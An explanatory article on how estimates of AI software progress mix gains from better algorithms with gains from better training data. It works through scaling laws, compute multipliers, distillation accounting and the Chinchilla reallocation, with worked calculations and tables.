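# Separating algorithmic improvements from data gains in estimates of AI progress

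## What do estimates of algorithmic progress measure, and why is data mixed into them?

Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models measure how fast the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it halves roughly every eight months. Forecasters use such figures to predict how soon a developer with a fixed budget will be able to build a model with a given capability.

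Most estimates of algorithmic progress rely on subtraction. A researcher takes the improvement in models over some period, removes the part that bigger computing budgets explain, and calls the remainder algorithmic. That remainder also includes gains from the better training text that developers found over the same period. For this reason Anson Ho, joint first author of the 2024 paper, now thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. Writing in 2026 for the research organisation Epoch AI, he uses the term "software progress", which covers gains from either methods or data. Methods are everything in training apart from compute and data, such as the network's architecture or the learning-rate schedule. Data is the corpus, the body of text the model learns from.

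### Tokens, parameters and training compute

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. During training, a procedure called an optimizer changes the parameters in many small steps to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

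Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this process takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple way to count them. To process one token, a model with N parameters performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per token, and for a training run of D tokens

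C ≈ 6ND.

For GPT-3 the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. This is an approximation that leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. The formula also has no term for what the tokens contain, because training on a token of spam takes as much compute as training on a token from a physics textbook.

### Loss and the scaling law

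The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to each actual next token in a test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one tenth would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, in this case 10, and is the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. Lower is better for both. Either number is hard to interpret without knowing the test text, because some texts are easier to predict than others.

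Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results, known as a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly these penalties shrink as N and D grow.

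In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and they re-estimated the constants from data points they read off a published chart. Their values are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, the parameter and token penalties are each about 0.36 and the predicted loss is 2.53. Doubling the tokens doubles the compute and lowers the token penalty to about 0.28, while the parameter penalty is unchanged, so the predicted loss falls to 2.45.

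These constants depend on the text the models were trained on. E in particular is a property of that text, and Kaplan and colleagues note that some of the constants in their own version of the law depend even on how the text is split into tokens. The formula includes the number of tokens but not their quality, so a developer who switches to a cleaner corpus will generally get a different curve even if N and D stay the same.

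### The compute multiplier

Researchers compare different kinds of improvements by converting them into compute. If an old recipe needs 10^21 FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 10^20, the compute multiplier is 10, whether the new recipe has a better optimizer, a cleaner corpus or both.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation step by step, under the name compute-equivalent gain:

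1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute and the improvement, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The models in steps 1 to 3 should split their compute between parameters and tokens as well as possible, because a poor split would inflate the estimate. In step 3, the hypothetical extra compute is used for more training on the old kind of text.

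Davidson and colleagues applied this to improvements that developers make after the main training run, using other researchers' published results. They measure data and techniques in the same unit. Prompting a model to reason step by step has a multiplier above 9 on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Further training on a carefully cleaned scientific corpus has a multiplier of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematical ones. Many of these figures are rough or are lower bounds, but noise alone can't explain the gap between the last two, so the multiplier of a corpus depends heavily on what is tested.

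The gain from a new recipe can also depend on the size of the training run. If the new recipe's curve of performance against compute is steeper than the old one's, the gap between them widens as compute grows, and a single number describes the gain at only one level of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new recipe with compute C/f(C) matches the old recipe with compute C. Most historical estimates assume that this function is constant.

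### How the remainder arises

The cleanest way to obtain a multiplier is to train models with old and new recipes while holding everything else fixed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They retrained well-known classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019, the number of operations needed had fallen by a factor of 44. All the classifiers were trained on the same images, so better data cannot account for any of that reduction.

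Hernandez and Brown also split the gain into two parts. The most efficient network needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet did, and each pass took half as much compute. The first part is a gain in data efficiency, in the sense that the network needed to see each image far fewer times, but it came entirely from methods. If the images had changed between 2012 and 2019, these two numbers would not have been enough to show that.

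With language models, the training text did change. Most estimates for them use the published record of past models instead of new training runs. According to Ho's account for Epoch AI, such an estimate requires each model's training compute, release date, and some measure of its capability. The researcher then looks for later models that reach the same capability with less compute, or fits a statistical model that relates the three quantities.

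Ho and colleagues took the second route with 231 language models. For each they had the perplexity on a standard test text, the publication date, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. They started from the scaling law and let the passage of time multiply both N and D. A model published in year Y behaves as if it had trained on

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

tokens, where Y₀ is a reference year and β′ is a rate that the fit determines. Parameters get a rate of their own. If two models have the same N and D and the later one has the lower perplexity, the fit can accommodate the difference only through the year. The year therefore stands in for whatever changed between the two dates and went unrecorded, which includes the optimizer and the architecture, and also the corpus.

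Researchers used the same kind of subtraction before language models. Hernandez and Brown describe a 2013 study in which Katja Grace examined progress in several fields of computing. For chess and Go, she estimated how much doubling the hardware increases playing strength, and attributed the rest of the improvement to software.

A remainder also inherits any errors in what is subtracted. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, the less an extra unit of compute helps in the fitted model, the more of the observed improvement is attributed to efficiency. The effect of extra compute is hard to determine from the historical record because, according to Epoch AI's summary of the 2024 paper, larger budgets and better recipes tended to arrive together.

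### Three ways data can change

A developer can change the data behind a model in three ways: use more tokens, use better tokens, or divide a fixed amount of compute differently between tokens and parameters. The table applies the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues to five hypothetical training runs.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
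| Reference | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 |
| More tokens | 1 billion | 40 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 2.45 |
| Better tokens, each worth two of the old | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.45 |
| Better optimizer, which gets twice as much from each token | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.45 |
| Larger model, fewer tokens | 4 billion | 5 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.63 |

More tokens cause the least trouble. They cost compute, the compute is in the record, and an estimate will count the improvement as scaling.

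The columns don't record token quality, so the run with the better corpus and the run with the better optimizer have the same values throughout. With the old recipe, a developer would need about 1.9 times the compute to reach a loss of 2.45. Both runs therefore get a multiplier of 1.9, and no statistical analysis of these columns can identify which one used the new corpus. More models of the same kind would not help without a description of their training text. Ho and colleagues write of their own results that whether a fall in data requirements came from better data or from better use of data is "not a question that our model equips us to answer".

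The example simplifies by assuming that the better corpus lowers loss on the same test text. In practice, a new corpus may well improve a model's answers to exam questions while doing little for its predictions of newspaper prose, so which corpus is better depends on what is being tested. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment that trains models on corpora from different years, compares the models by benchmark scores because loss on a single fixed text is not a fair common measure when the training corpora differ.

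The run in the last row uses as much compute as the reference run but does worse, because it has too many parameters for so few tokens. A run that divided compute better between the two could reach the same loss with about half as much, without any new text or a new optimizer. This saving counts as algorithmic progress in an estimate that uses only total compute, but it can in principle be attributed to scaling if N and D are recorded separately. Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to train smaller models on more tokens was a correction of this sort.

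In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) objects to the habit of dividing progress into compute and a remainder, and asks forecasters to separate compute, algorithms and data. He believes that data makes up a large part of the remainder, but he bases this on experience in the field, not on measurements of his own. His essay is therefore better evidence that the remainder needs dividing than of how large the parts are.

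How much of past progress came from algorithms and how much from data affects what progress to expect next. Anyone can copy a published optimizer and use it on a larger model, but a corpus may be harder to build on. Most of the public corpora in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* are selections from a single archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and selection can improve a finite stock only so far. New material from experts is expensive. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply labelled data, at around $1 billion each. Text that developers commission with particular tests in mind may also improve performance much less on tasks that the tests leave out.

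## Where is the line drawn between algorithms, data and compute?

Researchers agree that a bigger training run counts as compute, but not on how to classify better training text. Some avoid the question by giving every model the same data. Others treat the amount of data as a separate cause of progress, or put everything except compute into a single category. The same filter for web pages can therefore count as algorithmic progress in one estimate and as data progress in another.

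### Using the same data for every model

Hernandez and Brown kept data gains out of their 44-fold saving by training every network on the same ImageNet pictures. OpenAI, their employer, then invited other researchers to submit further improvements. For the image benchmark, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* prohibits other pictures and human-written captions but allows automated augmentation, in which a program makes altered copies of the existing pictures, for example by cropping them. It does not restrict training data for translation, the other task OpenAI tracked. An entrant who needed less compute because of a cleaner set of translated sentences could have submitted the whole saving as algorithmic efficiency.

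Even the image rule leaves some room for work on data. It fixes the collection of pictures but has no provision about leaving some out, so a program that dropped mislabelled pictures would apparently comply, and its saving would count as algorithmic. This loophole is minor for ImageNet, which people had already sorted and labelled, but it would be large for language models, because much of the work of preparing a corpus is deciding which web pages to discard.

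Even when the data is fixed, the result depends on other choices, such as when training stops and what accuracy is the target. In the rerun by Hernandez and Brown, AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the pictures. If training had ended there, the factor would have been 30 instead of 44. The target matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated from a fitted model that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves about every three weeks. Progress looks faster with a hard target because an old recipe might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

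The border between algorithms and compute depends on the unit of measurement. Hernandez and Brown count arithmetic operations (FLOP), so running the same operations faster on the same chip doesn't change their figure. They found that the operations needed to match ResNet-50, a network from 2015, fell tenfold in about four years. In a contest called DAWNBench, entrants cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. Better algorithms contributed to that drop, but so did cheaper cloud computing and better use of the hardware, which estimates in FLOP leave out.

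### Giving the amount of data its own share

Erdil and Besiroglu compared published ImageNet classifiers that had learned from different numbers of pictures. They fitted the formula

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C increases with the logarithm of training compute and D with the logarithm of the number of training pictures. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a shortage of pictures limits accuracy however much compute a developer uses. Both C and D also increase with the year of publication. The effect of the year on C represents algorithms that make better use of compute, and its effect on D represents algorithms that make better use of pictures.

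Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. In their fitted model, a year of algorithmic progress has about the same effect as doubling compute. It also has the effect of adding 38% more images, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% fewer to 134% more, so the evidence that algorithms reduce the need for data is weak.

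They then divided the improvement between pairs of well-known models among algorithms, compute and the number of pictures. They used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be changed. Three of their comparisons show the range:

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | No change |
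| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Wherever the later model had more pictures, their number is credited with between 12% and 28% of the progress, which Ho and colleagues summarise as 10–30%. This share reflects only the quantity of data, because the formula includes the number of pictures but not what they show or how accurate their labels are. If later collections were also better, the benefit appears as an effect of the year and is therefore counted as algorithmic progress. If a developer discards half of a collection as useless and accuracy stays the same, the formula shows less data and better algorithms, although only the data changed.

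The numbers are also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu report that their sample was too small to estimate the effect of data reliably without assumptions about which values are plausible. When they refitted the model to resampled data without those assumptions, about 5% of the fits gave unrealistic values for this effect.

### Counting the same tokens twice

A separate term for the number of pictures makes sense in image recognition because a network usually trains on the same pictures many times. A developer can use the same compute for 90 passes through one million pictures or nine passes through ten million. Language models have often been trained on most of their text only once. In that case, D in the formula C ≈ 6ND is both the size of the corpus and the number of tokens processed, so the compute figure already includes the processing of every additional token.

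Suppose a developer trains a successor model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens. Training compute rises by a factor of 100, which already includes the increase in tokens. Crediting the larger corpus with another factor of 10, for a total of 1,000, would count those tokens twice. If each new token is also worth two of the old ones, that adds a further gain of about a factor of 2.

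Ho and colleagues avoid this error because they credit algorithms only with the sum of two yearly rates, one for parameters and one for tokens. They count actual growth in parameters and tokens as scaling. Hernandez and Brown take the same view when they imagine scaling up a 2012 model until it matches one from 2018. They include in the larger run any extra data the model needs to avoid overfitting (memorising its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones).

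Good text may run out, and a developer could then no longer get ten times as many tokens by paying for the compute. That would limit scaling, but the tokens developers had already found would still not count as a separate gain in efficiency.

### Putting everything except compute together

Gundlach and colleagues define a training algorithm to include everything except compute, such as architecture, optimizers and the balance between data and parameters. A new corpus is therefore an algorithmic change under their definition. But in their experiments they trained every model on the same corpus of web pages, C4, and used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They also collected published estimates of the gains from better tokenizers (a factor of 1.68) and better data (a factor of at most 3), but left them out of their main totals as too uncertain. Their main result therefore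 excludes data gains that their definition would count as algorithmic, and anyone who compares it with a historical estimate has to allow for the difference.

Other researchers also use "algorithmic" in this broad sense. The survey *Compute Efficient Deep Learning Algorithmic Trends and Opportunities* (2023) includes changing the data, or the order in which a model sees it, among the ways to make training algorithmically efficient. "Software progress" has the same broad meaning in Anson Ho's article for Epoch AI, while Millidge proposes dividing it into algorithms and data. His proposal in a way returns to an older view, since the 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown begins by naming algorithmic innovation, data and compute as the three drivers of progress.

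### Improvements that are hard to classify

Software is hard to divide into algorithms and data because many improvements to data are themselves programs. Hard cases include synthetic text, which a model writes for other models to learn from, and distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Reinforcement-learning environments are also hard to classify. They are simulated tasks, such as using a working copy of a website, in which a model acts and receives a score that guides its further training.

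The table shows where each improvement goes under three of the conventions. It has no column for "everything except compute", because under that convention all seven count as software.

| Improvement | Same corpus for every model | Separate term for the amount of data | Separate terms for algorithms and data | Compute outside the final training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tokenizer | Counts | Algorithms | Algorithms | Very little |
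| Deduplication code | Counts if it only removes text | Algorithms, while the amount of data falls | Data | Little |
| Classifier that filters web pages | Counts if its own training used no outside text | Algorithms, while the amount of data falls | Data | One reading of every candidate page |
| Synthetic text | Excluded if the generator learned from other text | Data for its volume, algorithms for its quality | Data | Training and running the generator |
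| Distillation | Excluded if the teacher learned from other text | Algorithms | Unclear | Training and running the teacher |
| Human-written examples | Excluded | Data for their volume, algorithms for their quality | Data | None |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Excluded | No obvious unit | Data, though the learning procedure is an algorithm | The model's own attempts |

In the column with separate terms, a gain belongs to data if the training text changes and the training procedure stays the same, even if code produced the new text. Deduplication is therefore a data improvement. An advantage of this rule is that researchers can test it by using the same procedure to train on the old corpus and on the new one.

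Tokenizers are harder to classify under the rule. If a new tokenizer represents the same documents with 20% fewer tokens, D falls by 20%, and so does the compute for one pass through the documents. The table classifies this reduction as algorithmic because the text hasn't changed, but an analyst who looks only at token counts would see a smaller corpus. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which an inefficient tokenizer raised training costs by up to 68%.

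The last column matters because most records of training compute cover only the final run. The amount of filtering compute they leave out, relative to training, depends on the relative sizes of the classifier and the model being trained. A classifier with n parameters needs about 2n operations to process a token. If it keeps a fraction k of the tokens, filtering the corpus for a model with N parameters takes n/(3kN) times as much compute as training that model. For example, filtering with a 100-million-parameter classifier that keeps a tenth of the tokens adds a third to the training compute of a 1-billion-parameter model, but only about 0.3% to that of a 100-billion-parameter model. The unrecorded compute is thus substantial in small experiments and negligible at the frontier, where developers can also reuse the filtered corpus for later models.

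Synthetic text can take far more compute. A generator with M parameters also needs roughly 2M operations per token it writes, so generating the text takes M/(3N) times as much compute as training a model with N parameters on it once. If a generator with 30 billion parameters writes the corpus for a model with 1 billion, producing the text takes ten times as much compute as training on it, not counting the generator's own training or any discarded drafts.

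Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that text written by people is expensive but takes no compute to produce, while machine-generated text is cheap but takes a lot of compute. A developer who replaces web pages with answers written by doctors can therefore achieve a high compute multiplier and still spend more money than before.

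### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

Distillation does not fit the rule about what changed, because the teacher changes what the student learns at every token. In ordinary training, the correct answer is the single token that comes next in the text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studies a form of distillation in which the student is instead trained to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives to all possible next tokens. The student benefits from the data and compute used to train the teacher, but the record of its own training run includes neither.

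Suppose a student model with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and performs as well as an ordinary model trained with ten times as much compute, or 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Its teacher has 10 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The teacher must also process the student's 20 billion tokens, which takes another 2 × 10 billion × 20 billion, or 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

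| What the calculation includes | Compute per student (FLOP) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^20 | 10 |
| Also running the teacher | 5.2 × 10^20 | 2.3 |
| Also training the teacher, shared by 100 students | 6.4 × 10^20 | 1.9 |
| Also training the teacher, shared by 10 students | 1.7 × 10^21 | 0.7 |
| Also training the teacher, for one student | 1.25 × 10^22 | 0.1 |

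The teacher has to serve at least 18 students before distillation saves compute. With one student, distillation takes ten times as much compute as ordinary training. If the developer stores the teacher's predictions and reuses them for many students, the compute used to run the teacher is also shared, and the compute-savings multiplier can approach 10 again.

Experiments by Busbridge and colleagues support the general pattern. They trained students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's loss. They conclude that distillation beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and if the amount of training the student gets stays below a limit that rises with the student's size. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is better. A better teacher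 doesn't always help, because beyond a certain point the student can no longer match the teacher's predictions and its loss gets worse.

DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, is an early example. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That suggests a multiplier of about 33. If BERT's own training is included, the total is 103% of BERT's compute and there is no saving. If ten such models shared the compute used to train BERT, each would account for 13%, and the multiplier would be about 8. Even without counting BERT's training, 33 is somewhat too high, because a proper comparison would use the compute needed to train an ordinary model to 97% of BERT's level, which is less than BERT took.

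In his Epoch AI article, Ho warns that records of training compute usually include only the compute used to train the small model, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency. Distillation can't fully explain the fast measured progress, because some of the estimated rates he reviews are still very high despite attempts to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

### Why cheap students don't move the frontier

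A student model can reach a known capability with less compute because a teacher with that capability has already been trained. The first model at a new level has no such teacher. Ho gives the example of a developer whose largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. Distillation would let the developer reproduce that model's abilities with less compute, but it would not produce greater abilities from another 10^25 FLOP. Ho therefore thinks distillation is probably less important for frontier models, though he sees some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from the larger GPT-4.5.

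Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can't reach a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data or compute. So although the student ended up with a lower loss than its teacher in some of their experiments, outperforming a weak teacher doesn't prove that distillation can take the best models further.

The argument is weaker for synthetic text. An existing model can write exercises for a much larger successor, or check solutions and discard the wrong ones. The selected text may be better than the model's unfiltered output. Generating the text also takes relatively little compute when the successor is much larger. If a generator with 30 billion parameters writes the corpus for a model with 300 billion, generation adds only about 3% to the training compute. Whether such text improves frontier models has to be measured and can't be inferred from the accounting of distillation.

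### Which convention suits which purpose

Separate terms for algorithms and data are best for explaining past progress, since the question is what caused the improvement. Experiments with a single corpus measure methods most cleanly, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from data. Distilled models need separate treatment, because otherwise the compute that went into their teachers is counted as an improvement in software.

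Forecasters need different figures for different questions. To forecast when a small developer will be able to afford an existing capability, they should use total software progress, including distillation. The teacher model already exists, so only the cost of running it or the price of access matters. To forecast when the best models will reach a new level, they should exclude models distilled from larger ones, or add the teacher's compute to the student's. Separating data from methods, as Millidge calls for, also helps with forecasts several years ahead.

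Rules based on compute must specify what to count for each model and how high to set the threshold. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute as the measure because it rises with the cost of a model, so the rules fall mainly on well-funded developers, and because others can verify it without seeing the training data. However, a measure that ignores the training data also misses any improvement in that data.

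Casper and colleagues recommend counting all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system. They warn of a "distillation loophole" in the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, which let a developer leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines count compute for both teacher models and data curation. To show what a narrow count can omit, Casper and colleagues cite the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3. That figure excludes the compute for training R1, a more powerful model that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled as part of producing V3.

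They would exempt teachers and corpora that are already freely available, because anyone can start from those. In the example above, a developer with a free teacher would report 5.2 × 10^20 FLOP, while one that trained its own would report 1.25 × 10^22. To stop developers from releasing a teacher just to avoid counting it, regulators could still include anything the same developer had published in the previous six months or so. Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from the training data. A filter that makes the model more capable would count, even if it worked in much the same way.

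To decide how high to set the threshold, regulators need to know total software progress, whether it comes from data or methods. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, performance that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP in two years, well below the threshold. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest revising thresholds as often as every three or six months. They also propose a second, independent threshold measured in money, which would cover a developer that buys expensive human-written data to use less compute.

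## Does the Chinchilla reallocation count as an algorithmic gain?

Between 2020 and 2022, the standard advice on dividing training compute between parameters and tokens changed. A developer who followed the new advice could reach the same loss with less compute while keeping the same architecture, optimizer and source of text. This reduction is hard to classify as an algorithmic gain or a data gain, because it comes from a better choice of model size and token count but requires several times more text.

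### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most extra compute should go into a bigger model. In their fit, the best number of parameters for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. They had found that larger models learn more from each token, so it seemed efficient to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off.

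Over the next two years, developers built larger models but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, but was trained on the same number of tokens. MT-NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. They found the lowest loss that any of their training runs reached at each level of compute, compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, and fitted the scaling law. These methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for the growth of parameters with compute, so parameters and tokens should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for ten times the compute. For Gopher's budget, this meant a model about a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more than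 four times as many tokens. They trained such a model and called it Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
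| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| Perplexity on WikiText-103 | 7.75 | 7.16 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It also needs about a quarter of the compute to run, a saving that a multiplier based on training compute doesn't include.

Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than how they divided compute. Both were trained on MassiveText, with its subsets sampled in slightly different proportions, but Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam), a slightly different tokenizer and a more precise stored copy of its parameters. In a side experiment with a 680-million-parameter model, the optimizer and the extra precision together clearly lowered the loss. Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include passages from the perplexity tests. Hoffmann and colleagues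 therefore give more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also reports a cleaner test at a much smaller scale. It compares two models trained with 10^21 FLOP and matching settings, one of the size Kaplan's rule recommends (4.74 billion parameters) and one of the size the paper's own analysis recommends (2.80 billion). The smaller model performed better, but the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated imply that the better split of compute between parameters and data saves only about a tenth of the compute at this scale. The experiments are good evidence for the direction of the correction, but any figure for the saving at GPT-3's scale depends on the fitted formula.

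### Why Kaplan's fit was off

Much of the error came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers the network can process. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters but about half of the total in a model with 20 million. As a small model grows, the rest of the network grows faster than the embeddings, so leaving out the embeddings makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

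Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tested this explanation by using Hoffmann's formula to simulate Kaplan's study. They generated training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's range, from about 800 non-embedding parameters to 1.6 billion, and left the embeddings out of both model size and compute. The exponent for parameters was 0.74 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.78 with the re-estimated ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

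Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the training steps over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models and read off losses partway through. A model's loss at that point is higher than if its schedule had ended there. In Pearce and Song's experiments, switching from Kaplan's scheme to Hoffmann's raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted a fall. Pearce and Song used tiny models, so their result doesn't rule out a larger effect elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues, who also draw on a 2024 study by Porian and colleagues, list another cause, which is that Kaplan's warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises from zero, was the same length for models of every size.

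None of these corrections required a new technique, but finding the better rule took research compute, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to do it.

### Deriving the multiplier

To convert the change of advice into a compute multiplier, Gundlach and colleagues assume that Hoffmann's formula is true and that developers had been following Kaplan's rule. They then calculate how much compute a developer with the best split would have needed to reach the same loss. For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use to represent 2023, the calculation has four steps.

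1. Apply Kaplan's rule, which they write as N = 3.6 × 10^-6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27. It gives a model with 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens.
2. Put these numbers into Hoffmann's formula, L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28. The parameter penalty is 0.094, the token penalty is 0.433 and the predicted loss is 2.216.
3. Find the smallest budget that reaches this loss. With C = 6ND, the loss is lowest where moving a little compute from parameters to tokens, or back, no longer helps. At that point 0.34 × 406.4/N^0.34 equals 0.28 × 410.7/D^0.28. Solving for compute gives C_opt = 5.4 × 10^19/(L − 1.69)^6.51, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.
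4. Divide 1.3 × 10^22 by 3.5 × 10^21. The multiplier is about 3.7.

The best model for the smaller budget has 3.2 billion parameters and trains on 183 billion tokens. The developer saves nearly three quarters of the compute but needs more than four times as much text.

The multiplier depends on the compute budget. At around 6 × 10^18 FLOP, Kaplan's rule and Hoffmann's formula give the same model size, about 180 million parameters, so the multiplier is 1. It rises to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and to about 11 at GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23, because the two rules diverge as budgets grow. Any estimate of this gain therefore needs to include the compute budget it applies to.

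The multiplier also depends on how one reads Kaplan's paper. At 10^21 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' version of Kaplan's rule recommends 7.7 billion parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues derived 4.68 billion from the same paper. The likely reason for the difference is that Kaplan's rule uses the compute a run would take with very small batches, which is about half of what it takes at the batch size Kaplan's paper recommends. Halving the budget before applying the rule gives 4.6 billion parameters. With Hoffmann's smaller models as the baseline, the multiplier falls from 3.7 to about 2.2 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and from 11 to about 6 at GPT-3's scale.

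### What GPT-3 could have saved

The figure of 11 applies to a developer who followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and GPT-3's developers did not. For their compute budget, the rule as Gundlach and colleagues write it gives 507 billion parameters and 101 billion tokens. GPT-3 had about a third as many parameters and three times as many tokens, so it was much closer to the best split.

Gundlach and colleagues do not calculate GPT-3's multiplier, but their method requires only its actual parameter and token counts. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters give a parameter penalty of 0.061, and its 300 billion training tokens give a token penalty of 0.251. Its predicted loss is 2.00. The best split of compute between parameters and tokens would reach that loss with about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 used 3.15 × 10^23, so its multiplier is about 3. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues, who applied the Chinchilla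 scaling law directly and estimated a 2- to 4-fold saving for the largest models of the time.

The estimates of 3 and 11 both rest on constants that fit the underlying data poorly. Besiroglu and colleagues traced part of the problem to rounding. The exponent for tokens is 0.2849 in the Chinchilla paper's source files but 0.28 in the printed text, and using the rounded value adds about 13% to the token penalty at 100 billion tokens. Re-estimating all the constants improved the fit further. Small changes in the constants matter because step 3 takes the amount by which the loss exceeds 1.69 and raises it to the power of 6.5, so a 1% error in that amount becomes an error of nearly 7% in compute.

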